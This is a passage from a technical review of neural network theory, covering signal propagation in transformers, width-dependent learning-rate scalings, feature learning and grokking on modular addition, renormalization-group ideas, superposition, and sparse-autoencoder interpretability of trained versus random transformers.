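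This rule is enough to recover both parts of Yaida's recursion for the four-point vertex. The diagrams for the variance of Ĝ have two wavy lines, which give the layer's new fluctuation when they belong to the same neuron and the fluctuation inherited from the previous layer when they belong to different neurons. Guillen and colleagues later used Feynman diagrams for the neural tangent kernel, which led to the finite-width results for ReLU-like functions described earlier.

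### Residual connections and layer normalization

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or image patches), each represented by a vector of n numbers. Its blocks have residual connections, and in the usual modern design each block first applies layer normalization to its input. For each token, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's n entries from every entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation.

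Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, calculate what this does to the kernel. To leading order, normalization replaces K(x, x′) with the correlation

ρ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) / √(K(x, x) K(x′, x′))

A feed-forward block then multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies the activation function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector:

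K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = K^(ℓ)(x, x′) + C_X E[s(w) s(w′)]

where w and w′ are Gaussian with variance C_W and correlation ρ, and C_X sets the variance of the second matrix. As in the residual networks with batch normalization that De and Smith studied, the kernel grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially, so no special values of C_W and C_X are necessary.

The recursion also shows how well such a network keeps inputs apart. If ReLU blocks have C_W = 1 and C_X = 2, each block adds 1 to the kernel of a single input. Starting from K = 1, block ℓ then moves the correlation 1/(ℓ+1) as far as an ordinary ReLU layer would. Two perpendicular inputs reach a correlation of about 0.64 after 100 blocks, a value that a plain critical ReLU network passes in four layers.

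Dinan and colleagues leave out finite-width corrections, which they estimate would have quadrupled the length of their paper. The calculation is short, though, for one input and feed-forward blocks alone. Normalization gives every block an input of the same length, so a block whose output is too large by chance doesn't make the next one too large. The blocks' contributions to Ĝ are independent, and their errors partly cancel in the sum. With 50 ReLU blocks at width 1,000 and the usual 4,000 neurons inside each block, Ĝ varies by about half a percent between draws, compared with about 50 percent in a plain ReLU network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. The L/n growth of fluctuations in plain networks therefore doesn't carry over to the signal size in this design.

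### Attention and the recommended scalings

Feed-forward blocks treat each token separately. Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies every token's normalized vector by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, each with C = n/H entries, where H is the number of heads. The score between tokens t and t′ is

q_t · k_t′ / √C

A softmax function turns the scores for token t into positive weights that add up to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix combines the heads' outputs.

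Dinan and colleagues find that at initialization the scores have mean zero and are approximately Gaussian, with corrections of order 1/C, not 1/n. Their three test models have widths of 768, 1,024 and 2,048, but all have 64 entries per head because the wider models have more heads. Widening a model this way doesn't bring its scores any closer to Gaussian.

The kernel again grows linearly, but attention also makes tokens more alike in a way that feed-forward blocks don't. If all the attention weights equal 1/T for a sequence of T tokens, every token receives the same average vector. The absolute differences between tokens stay the same while the vectors grow, so the differences shrink relative to the vectors' size.

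#### Learning rates for each group of weights

Dinan and colleagues choose the initial variances and learning rates so that signals and the change in the output per training step stay the same size at every width. The results depend on the optimizer, and most transformers are trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient.

| Parameters | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, AdamW |
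|---|---|---|---|
| Word and positional embeddings | 1 | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Attention and feed-forward weights | 1/n | 1/n | n^(−3/2) |
| Separate output weights | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

The entries show only how each quantity scales with width. Word embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and positional embeddings encode each token's position. The AdamW column follows from the one before it because AdamW divides by the typical gradient, which is of order 1/√n for an embedding or a hidden weight, and this makes the update √n times too large. Under AdamW, embeddings should therefore have a learning rate n times that of hidden weights, whereas common practice gives both the same rate. Many language models reuse the word embeddings as output weights, and the output then needs an extra factor of 1/√n.

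These are the NTK versions of the scalings. Dinan and colleagues also give the family that leads to maximal-update scaling.

#### What the tests found

They first trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters to classify ImageNet photographs. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each scaling, then repeated the best settings with three random seeds. The NTK scaling gave better accuracy than a uniform learning rate and fewer spikes in the middle of training. A scaling halfway between NTK and maximal-update did best, and maximal-update scaling did worst.

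The tuned learning rate for the attention and feed-forward weights was nearly the same under the NTK and uniform scalings. Dinan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the positional embeddings, which learned roughly a thousand times faster. So the theory revealed a real fault in common practice, but the test provides little evidence for or against its other recommendations.

The language results were mixed. For BART-large, with 405 million parameters, the uniform learning rate gave a marginally better model, although the NTK scaling was less sensitive to a learning rate that was too low. For R2C2, with 2.7 billion parameters, the NTK scaling learned faster at first, but the runs were untuned and stopped after 15,000 of the planned 200,000 steps. The scalings are predictions about what happens as width changes, and none of these comparisons varied a model's width while holding the rest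 fixed.

### Attention in 2025 and 2026

Dinan and colleagues keep the sequence length fixed. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) studies how attention depends on sequence length, using the random energy model from physics, in which every state of a system has an independent random energy. Tokens correspond to states, and attention scores to energies. If the scores are small, each token averages over nearly the whole sequence and the tokens grow alike, while if they are large, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

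For independent Gaussian scores, the transition happens when their standard deviation reaches √(2 ln T), which is about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens and 5.3 for a million. This threshold grows with the sequence length, but only as √(ln T). The vision transformer of Dinan and colleagues started far below it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against a threshold of 3.2 for 196 image patches. If its scores were independent, each patch effectively averaged over about 150 others. *Two failure modes* combines this calculation with residual connections, normalization and feed-forward blocks to predict which initial settings allow training. Simulations with 1,024 tokens and vectors of 512 entries reproduced the transition qualitatively, with deviations that the paper attributes to finite size.

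*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) assumes uniform attention, Gaussian activations, and token vectors that all have the same length and the same correlation with one another. These assumptions give a closed recursion in which two numbers per layer describe the whole sequence. Real text is far less regular, since a few words are very common and a repeated word always starts with the same embedding. Dinan and colleagues leave the effects of vocabulary size, word frequencies and batch size to future work. Many current language models also contain parts that none of these three calculations covers, such as layers that send each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks.

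Training takes attention further from these assumptions. At leading order, the theory of Dinan and colleagues has a fixed NTK, so it can't describe a head that learns to find the subject of a verb. Such a head needs queries and keys that point in similar directions, whereas random ones are nearly perpendicular. With 64 entries per head, perfect alignment raises a score from about 1 to about 8, which is enough for one token to receive more than half of the attention in a sequence of a thousand. *Tensor Programs V* recommends dividing scores by C instead of √C because queries and keys may become correlated during training.

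## Tests on tasks where the learned features are known, 2020 to 2026

Some small tasks are well suited to testing a theory of learned features, because researchers know which features solve them and can look for those features in the trained weights. It's harder to test a theory on an attention head that finds the subject of a verb, because nobody can write down in advance what its weights should be. For ordinary image classifiers, researchers can at least measure how far training moves the kernel.

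### How quickly the kernel changes in practice

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer residual network normally on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs. They then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which freezes the NTK, and continued training. Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs, instead of at the start, reduced the error at least threefold, which wouldn't happen if the kernel never changed. Freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal training.

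The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, then slowly and steadily. Fort and colleagues also copied the network at different points in training and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. Copies made at the beginning ended up in separate regions of low loss, while copies made after two or three epochs ended up in the same one. Switching to normal training with a very small learning rate also did better than switching to the frozen kernel, but only when the switch came in those first epochs. A theory that expands around the random starting point therefore has to be accurate when the kernel is changing fastest.

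Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether wide networks have the practical advantages that a fixed kernel would bring. One advantage is fast training with methods that use the curvature of the loss. A theorem guarantees this if the network's gradients stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the initial weights. A two-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples failed this condition even with 10 million neurons. In theory, the change in the gradients shrinks only as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of neurons, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many neurons. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that such methods would be slow.

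Wenger and colleagues' other two tests are more direct. In the first, networks faced decision problems where they had to balance trying new options against using known ones, with the amount of exploration set according to NTK theory. The results were often no better than random choice, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. In the second, they trained networks on one task after another. Wide networks should forget less of the earlier tasks if their weights barely move, but for a 10-layer residual network, extra width reduced forgetting only when training was short. When they trained it to high accuracy on each task, its weights moved a lot at every width they tried, and extra width didn't help. They did not test maximal-update scaling.

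*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that the NTK is still a useful diagnostic. But a kernel only measures how similar two inputs are to the network. Testing whether a theory predicts the right features requires a task whose answer depends on known features.

### What one gradient step learns

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculated how the first gradient step changes the hidden weights of a two-layer network. If the output weights a_j stay fixed, the weight vector of neuron j changes by approximately

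Δw_j ≈ η μ₁ a_j v, with v = (1/P) Σ_i y_i x_i

where P is the number of training examples and μ₁ is the average slope of the activation function. Every neuron moves along the same vector v, and only the size and sign of the movement differ, so the change in the weight matrix has rank one. If the targets are +1 for cats and −1 for trucks, with equally many of each, v is half the difference between the average cat photograph and the average truck photograph. This is a crude feature, closer to a blurry template than to a whisker detector, but it comes from the data.

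Ba and colleagues analyze a setting where the inputs are Gaussian noise and v estimates the linear part of the target function. This direction stands out from the random initial weights only if the step is large enough. With plentiful data and as many neurons as input dimensions, the leading direction of the weight matrix has no overlap with the target's direction until ημ₁μ₁* reaches 1, where μ₁* is the size of the target's linear part. When this product reaches 2, the squared overlap is 0.75.

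The learning rate η also determines how useful the new features are. Suppose the width, the input dimension and the dataset grow together. If η stays fixed, the features after one step give better predictions than the random ones, but no better than the best linear function of the input. If η grows as √n, as in maximal-update scaling, the features after one step can outperform both that linear function and the NTK for certain targets.

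Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, subtract the linear part from the labels before training. The gradient for neuron j is then approximately proportional to

a_j H w_j

where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. If the target depends on only r of the d input directions, H w_j lies within those r directions, whatever w_j was. Damian and colleagues choose the weight decay in the first step so that it cancels the initial weights. After that step, nearly all of what a neuron responds to lies in the relevant directions, and only the output weights still need training.

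To learn a polynomial of degree q in d inputs that depends on only r directions, this method needs about d²r + dr^q examples, while a fixed kernel needs about d^q. For degree 4, 100 inputs and one relevant direction, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100 million, ignoring constant factors. In an experiment with 10 inputs, the target had a quadratic part and an equally large fourth-degree part along the same direction. The method learned both parts, whereas random features and the NTK learned only the quadratic one.

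The method fails when H misses some of the relevant directions. For a purely cubic target along one direction, the second derivatives average to zero, so the first step reveals almost nothing about that direction. Damian and colleagues argue, partly heuristically, that gradient methods then need at least about d^(q/2) examples for some targets. But a network that has already learned the direction from an easier target could learn the cubic one from few examples.

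The first correction in the effective theory contains this kind of feature too. Take a network with a linear hidden layer and the NTK scaling, and suppose its output starts at zero. One step then changes the average hidden kernel by

(η²/n) (v·x)(v·x′)

So the 1/n expansion gives the right direction from the data, but it requires this term to be small compared with the initial kernel. The large gains in these papers come from steps for which the term isn't small. Both papers assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that the target depends on a few directions, and they derive which directions the network finds.

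### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, because 150 exceeds 113 by 37. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a one at that number's position, and has to choose among 113 answers. In this format 5 is no closer to 6 than to 80, so the network has to learn how the numbers are related.

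In 2022 Power and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such tasks first memorize the training examples and only much later, often suddenly, get new examples right. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon fitted these pairs perfectly but did poorly on the rest for about 10,000 epochs. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it adds.

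The network places each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. It represents this position by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The identity

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine then give the position of the sum. Going past a full turn leads back to the start, just as modular addition requires. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals one only for the right answer.

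A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a quadratic formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. The outputs depended almost entirely on ten directions in the space of neurons, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed these directions, the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. The directions are features in the stricter sense used in interpretability research, because they have a clear meaning and removing them changes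 the network's behavior.

However, arranging the numbers in a circle doesn't determine which algorithm a network uses. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers arranged the numbers in circles and then used either this "Clock" algorithm or a different one called "Pizza".

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues traced the network's use of them through training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training data and did not use the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on these features, although the test loss stayed flat. Then weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, removed what the network had memorized, and the test loss dropped.

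### Weights in closed form

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a two-layer network with the activation function s(z) = z². Each hidden neuron has one frequency w and two random phases, φ and φ′, and its preactivation is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

Squaring this produces the term cos(w(a+b) + φ + φ′), along with others that involve a−b, a alone or b alone. The neuron's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ + φ′). In the sum over many neurons, every term that still contains a random phase averages out, which leaves

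½ Σ cos(w(a+b−c))

This sum is largest at the right answer. Neurons added beyond the number of frequencies repeat the same frequencies with other phases, which improves the cancellation but adds no new features.

Gromov then trained such networks with ordinary gradient descent and no weight decay. They grokked and learned periodic weights whose phases approximately satisfied the same condition. They reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula requires, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar agreement for sums of four numbers modulo 11. Other functions are much harder to learn. For a³ + ab² + b, accuracy on new pairs never rose above 1 percent, even with 90 percent of all pairs in the training set, and Gromov knew of no way to predict which functions a network can learn.

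Gromov constructed the formula rather than deriving it from the equations of training, but the experiments confirm it. The incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron are strongly correlated, so Gromov describes the network as "far away from the Gaussian limit". Gromov suggests that the methods of Roberts and Yaida might make the network's training solvable.

### Why the initial kernel can't add

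At infinite width, the kernel of a fully connected network depends on the inputs only through their inner products. In modular addition, the inner product of two different pairs is one if they have a number in common in the same position, and zero otherwise. The kernel between different pairs therefore takes only two values. For an unseen pair (a, b), the score of the answer c must then have the form

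constant + g_c(a) + h_c(b)

No such sum can represent modular addition, because a alone contains no information about a + b. The pairs (3, 4) and (2, 5) have the same answer, but the kernel treats them as unrelated. The training data may even count slightly against the right answer, because if (3, 4) is left out of the training set, no remaining pair that starts with 3 has the answer 7.

*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) uses the same symmetry to prove that networks with a fixed kernel can't reach a low squared error unless they train on at least a constant fraction of all pairs. It also shows that much better networks exist outside this regime and that gradient descent with regularization can find them in experiments. The proof leaves open whether a network with a fixed kernel could choose the right answer while its squared error is still high.

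### Delay as a move from lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay in grokking to slow feature learning. At first the network is lazy and fits the training examples with its initial kernel. Its features keep changing slowly, and much later they become good enough for it to generalize to new examples. On this account, grokking requires an initial kernel that suits the task poorly, a lazy start, and a dataset large enough for a network that learns features to generalize but too small for a fixed kernel to do so.

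They worked this out for a two-layer network that learns the target ½(β·x)². The initial kernel strongly favors linear functions, so with D inputs it needs about D² examples to learn a quadratic one. A network that learns the direction β needs only about D, so grokking can happen when the number of examples is between D and D². Increasing the output scale lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and making it small enough removed the delay. Changing the output scale also removed grokking from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is strong evidence because the experiment changed the supposed cause directly.

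Other explanations of grokking rely on weight decay or on a fall in the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. But Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a modular arithmetic task without weight decay, while the norm was rising. They suggest that a large initial norm matters in other experiments because it makes training lazy. However, the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained didn't grok without some form of regularization.

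*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) offers a way to combine these findings by describing training as a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, then a slow drift among solutions that already fit the training data. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a poorly chosen lazy initialization and lists changes that avoid it, such as larger targets or smaller initial weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as still unclear.

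*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another explanation, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one that is more efficient under weight decay. In 2023 Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict "ungrokking", in which a network stops generalizing when training continues on a smaller dataset, and then confirmed the prediction. The explanation is compatible with a move from lazy to rich training, since the generalizing circuit still has to form.

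The theory of Kumar and colleagues derives the direction β from the data for the quadratic target, but it doesn't derive the cosines for modular addition. There it predicts when the network will generalize and how to change that timing, and the prediction would be the same if the network learned the "Pizza" algorithm instead. A first-order 1/n expansion could describe the start of the movement toward β, while the kernel is still close to its initial value, but not the large change that follows.

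### A phase transition that produces the cosines

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive the cosines without assuming periodic weights. They apply an adaptive-kernel theory to the Bayesian version of a two-layer network with s(z) = z², and use the symmetries of the task to treat each frequency separately. One such symmetry is that adding 5 to every a shifts every answer by 5.

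Let Φ be the squared strength of a neuron's weights at one frequency, assumed equal for the two input numbers. From their equations, the negative logarithm of its probability is proportional to

Φ − gΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³

The first term comes from the random weights before training and makes a small Φ more likely. The second comes from the labels and makes a neuron more likely to respond to a and b at the same frequency. Here g is proportional to 1/n. The third is a weight-decay term of strength γ, which Rubin and colleagues added to keep Φ finite and the frequencies separate.

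When g is small, the lowest point is at Φ = 0. When g reaches 2√(γ/3), a second minimum at Φ = √(3/γ) becomes equally low. Some neurons then move to it while the rest stay random, much as droplets form in a vapor. This jump between separate minima is a first-order phase transition. The weights of the neurons that have moved are the cosines in Gromov's formula.

An expansion to first order in 1/n would miss this transition because it starts from Φ = 0 and treats gΦ² as a small correction. It would show a slight tendency for neurons to respond to both numbers at the same frequency, which correctly hints at the solution. But with the values Rubin and colleagues use, the second minimum lies at a Φ of about 170, while random weights typically have a Φ of about 0.0025. They note that only the phase before the transition connects smoothly to the Gaussian limit.

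The correction also cannot be small with this much data. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with 512 neurons on about 3,830 examples. If the earlier rough estimate for uncorrelated inputs applies here, the correction along the pattern of the labels would be about seven times as large as the quantity it corrects.

The derivation has limits as an explanation of grokking. It assumes that the network trains on all possible pairs, leaving none unseen. The error drops as the noise falls rather than as training time passes. The extra weight-decay term is artificial, although Rubin and colleagues found similar behavior with a more natural one. The theory also can't predict which frequencies a particular network will use. If p is prime, multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any frequency into any other, so nothing in the task favors 14 over 15. The frequencies that appear must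 depend on the random initial weights and the pairs in the training set.

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory more directly on a target with a linear and a cubic part along the same direction. They trained 200 networks with 150 inputs, 700 neurons and 3,000 examples, then repeated the test at larger sizes. The distribution of the weights along that direction agreed with the theory, and the agreement improved with size. The networks began to learn the cubic part with 3,000 examples, while a fixed kernel would need about half a million, because they had already found the direction from the linear part. Damian and colleagues had earlier found that an easier part of the target can help in this way.

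### Largest margins and models without neurons

The cosines also follow from assuming that training ends with the largest possible margin. The margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a given overall size. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem that Morwani and colleagues proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). The theorem covers two-layer networks with s(z) = z² and at least 4(p−1) hidden neurons. If such a network maximizes the margin over all possible pairs, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, the phases satisfy Gromov's condition, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

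This theorem derives the features from the task and the architecture, without reference to the initial weights. But it assumes that training reaches the largest margin, and it doesn't predict how long that takes. For p = 113 it requires all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. The two results are compatible because the transformer had a different architecture and saw only 30 percent of the pairs. Different networks can therefore learn the same type of feature but use a different number of them. A first-order 1/n expansion couldn't have produced this solution, because the largest margin doesn't depend on the starting point of the expansion.

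*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking of modular arithmetic in models that aren't neural networks, using the average gradient outer product. This is the matrix

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its inputs. M is large along the input directions that affect the output most. A kernel that uses M to compare inputs can therefore adapt to the labels, unlike the NTK at infinite width. Such a method computes features from the data instead of predicting them in advance. A model without neurons also has no width, so grokking of this kind can't depend on corrections in 1/n.

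Most of the networks in these modular addition experiments have one hidden layer or one transformer block, so the results provide little evidence about the effective theory's predictions for the ratio of depth to width. Gromov proposed looking for algorithmic tasks that require a deeper network, perhaps tasks with a hierarchical structure that would suit convolutional networks.

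## Renormalization ideas in interpretability, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the features for modular addition, a language model's features cannot be written down in advance. Interpretability researchers look for them in one trained network, whereas the effective theory describes averages over many random networks. Some physicists and AI safety researchers hope to connect the two approaches with the renormalization group, but the theory's Gaussian weights are an obstacle.

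### What the symmetry of random weights rules out

Because the weights are Gaussian, rotating a layer's neuron axes leaves the statistics of a random network unchanged, as the layer's action showed. Suppose a direction u in one network responds strongly to whiskers. For any rotation O, there is an equally probable network in which Ou responds the same way. Across the ensemble, the whisker direction is therefore equally likely to point anywhere, and no average can single out u. This holds at every width, so adding higher-order terms in 1/n doesn't change the result.

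Training weakens the rotational symmetry among a layer's neurons. The nonlinear activation function s acts on each neuron separately, so s(Oz) generally differs from O s(z) for a rotation O of the preactivations z, and training could align features with single neurons. But the neurons remain interchangeable, so an average over trained networks could at best show that some neuron responds to whiskers, not which one.

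The best reply to this objection is that the kernel doesn't depend on the choice of axes. One can write it as a sum of modes,

K(x, x′) = Σ_k λ_k φ_k(x) φ_k(x′)

where each φ_k is a function of the input and its eigenvalue λ_k measures how much the layer varies with that function. A theory that predicts the kernel therefore predicts the functions, though not where they are in the layer. Anyone with access to a particular network can then locate φ_k approximately by averaging φ_k(x) z(x) over many inputs, which gives a direction.

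The infinite-width kernel does not depend on the labels, so a network trained to tell cats from trucks has the same modes as one trained to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones in the same photographs.

### Modes that the data can't teach

The kernel does determine which functions a network can learn from a limited amount of data. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, use this to define a renormalization group over modes instead of layers. They start from a standard approximation for Gaussian process regression with P training examples and label noise of variance σ². On average, the prediction recovers a fraction

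λ_k / (λ_k + σ²/P)

of the target's component along mode k. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.01 is 91 percent learned, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.00001 is only 1 percent learned.

Howard and colleagues remove the weakest modes a few at a time by averaging over their possible values. Each removal leaves a regression problem of the same form but with more noise:

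σ² → σ² + (sum of the removed eigenvalues)

The network can't learn these modes, but they still add random variation to its output, which acts like label noise. In the example, removing 100,000 modes with eigenvalues of 0.00001 doubles the noise variance, and the learned fraction of the strong mode falls from 91 to 83 percent. The flow stops at the first mode that the network can learn from the data, so the dataset determines the stopping scale.

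They also use the flow to estimate how the error depends on the dataset size P. If the eigenvalues fall as k^−(1+α), the target's components follow the same pattern, and the labels have no noise, then the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to P and the squared error falls as P^−α. With α = 0.5, doubling the dataset reduces the squared error by about 29 percent. Earlier work had found the same exponent by another method.

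The simple rule assumes that the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables when the input varies. If they don't, the effective noise depends on the input, so some examples count more than others. Howard and colleagues tested this with a kernel that contains only a linear and a quadratic mode. The target was a fifth-degree polynomial that overlaps with neither, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Their theory predicts a small linear response, and regressions on many random datasets of 100 points showed one. The coefficient of this response is at most 0.03 by their formula for the settings they used, while the target has a typical size of 11.

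This was their only numerical test, and it involved no neural network. They leave finite-width corrections to future work. So far, the method determines how much of a fixed set of functions can be learned from a dataset, but a network that learns features also changes the set.

### Superposition

In a layer of n neurons, the kernel has at most n modes, and their directions are perpendicular. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, an activation vector h is a combination

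h = Σ_j a_j f_j

of m feature directions f_j, with m much larger than n. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so features interfere with one another. The arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of the coefficients a_j are nonzero for any one input.

A single neuron can represent two features if feature A sets its value h to +1 and feature B sets it to −1. The next layer recovers A with ReLU(h) and B with ReLU(−h), which fails only when both features are present. If each feature occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, both occur together in one input in 10,000. If the neuron represented only A, the network would miss B in 1 percent of inputs.

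With many neurons, even random directions interfere only moderately, because the overlap between two random unit vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n. If k features of similar strength are active, measuring one of them by projecting h onto its direction gives an error of about √(k/n). For 20 features in 2,000 dimensions, the error is about 10 percent.

In a random network, the 1/n corrections describe this interference. For two unrelated inputs, the correlation between their first-layer preactivations varies around zero by about 1/√n from one draw of the weights to the next, and the four-point vertex describes how these fluctuations pass through later layers. An untrained language model has tens of thousands of random token vectors in a few thousand dimensions, so they are already in superposition. The theory correctly predicts their typical overlap.

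Training doesn't have to leave the overlaps between features random. In the one-neuron example, the two features have an overlap of −1, which is worthwhile because they rarely occur together, and the width doesn't determine how often they do. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* discusses *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic studied small networks. They varied how sparse the features were and found a sharp transition between separate and superposed features. A first-order expansion around random weights would probably miss such a transition, as it does in modular addition. Comparing 1/n corrections directly with the overlaps in a trained network would show how far the corrections apply, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

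The theory's Gaussian distribution is compatible with sparse features. The distribution describes how a preactivation varies over random weights for a fixed input, while sparsity describes how a feature varies over inputs for fixed weights. A layer's preactivations can therefore be exactly Gaussian across the ensemble even if the layer has sparse features in every network.

### Sparse autoencoders

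If the superposition hypothesis is right, one should be able to recover the feature directions from a large sample of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this with two maps:

a = ReLU(W_enc h + b) and ĥ = W_dec a + c

The vector a has many more entries than h, often 16 to 64 times as many, and researchers call each entry a latent. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training minimizes

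‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ_j |a_j|

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct h while keeping most latents at zero. Newer versions often enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the largest latents. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

The symmetry objection doesn't affect this method. If we rotate all the activation vectors and rotate the two weight matrices and the bias c to match, neither the latents nor the loss changes. The latents' responses therefore depend only on the inner products between activation vectors, which make up the network's own kernel. A theory that predicted this kernel accurately enough for every pair of inputs would also predict which sets of latents minimize the loss. But the first-order theory can predict only small changes in the kernel, and a feature that occurs in very few inputs affects very few of its entries.

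The leading modes of the kernel aren't enough for this purpose. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders compress the activations of language models more efficiently than either principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance, or random directions with the same variances and covariances. The activations evidently have a sparse structure that their covariance doesn't capture.

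It is harder to establish whether the latents are the model's own features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Training twice on the same data can produce different dictionaries. A larger dictionary can also split one latent into several, for example replacing a latent for scientists with separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

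### Readable features in random transformers

Because an untrained language model already has sparse token vectors, a sparse autoencoder should find something in it too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

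- the trained model
- the model at its original random initialization
- a model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- a model randomized in the same way except for its input and output embeddings, which kept their trained values
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred

The autoencoders trained on 100 million tokens of text, with 64 latents for every dimension and 32 active at a time. A large language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents from each autoencoder, based on examples. It then used each explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent.

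In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions largely overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The usual reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The trained and randomized models differed more in what their latents responded to. In layer 20 of a fully randomized model, one latent responded to the token "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The automatic explanation described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the randomized versions it stayed low, so most latents responded to only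 one or a few tokens.

The kernel offers a simple explanation. Every occurrence of "Stark" starts with the same vector, and random layers give similar outputs for similar inputs, so these occurrences remain close together many layers later. The control removes this similarity, and its scores drop to near chance. Heap and colleagues make a related argument about superposition. If h = Σ a_j f_j, multiplying by any matrix W gives

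Wh = Σ a_j (W f_j)

which has the same sparse coefficients and new directions. In small experiments, they found that random networks with a ReLU can also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

Other researchers had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported that automatic scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues later found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess lacks the sparsity of language, since a useful concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare.

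Sparse autoencoders found latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations in the trained model, but not in the random one. The comparison also shows that a high average score doesn't prove that training produced the features.

### Random dictionaries for a trained model

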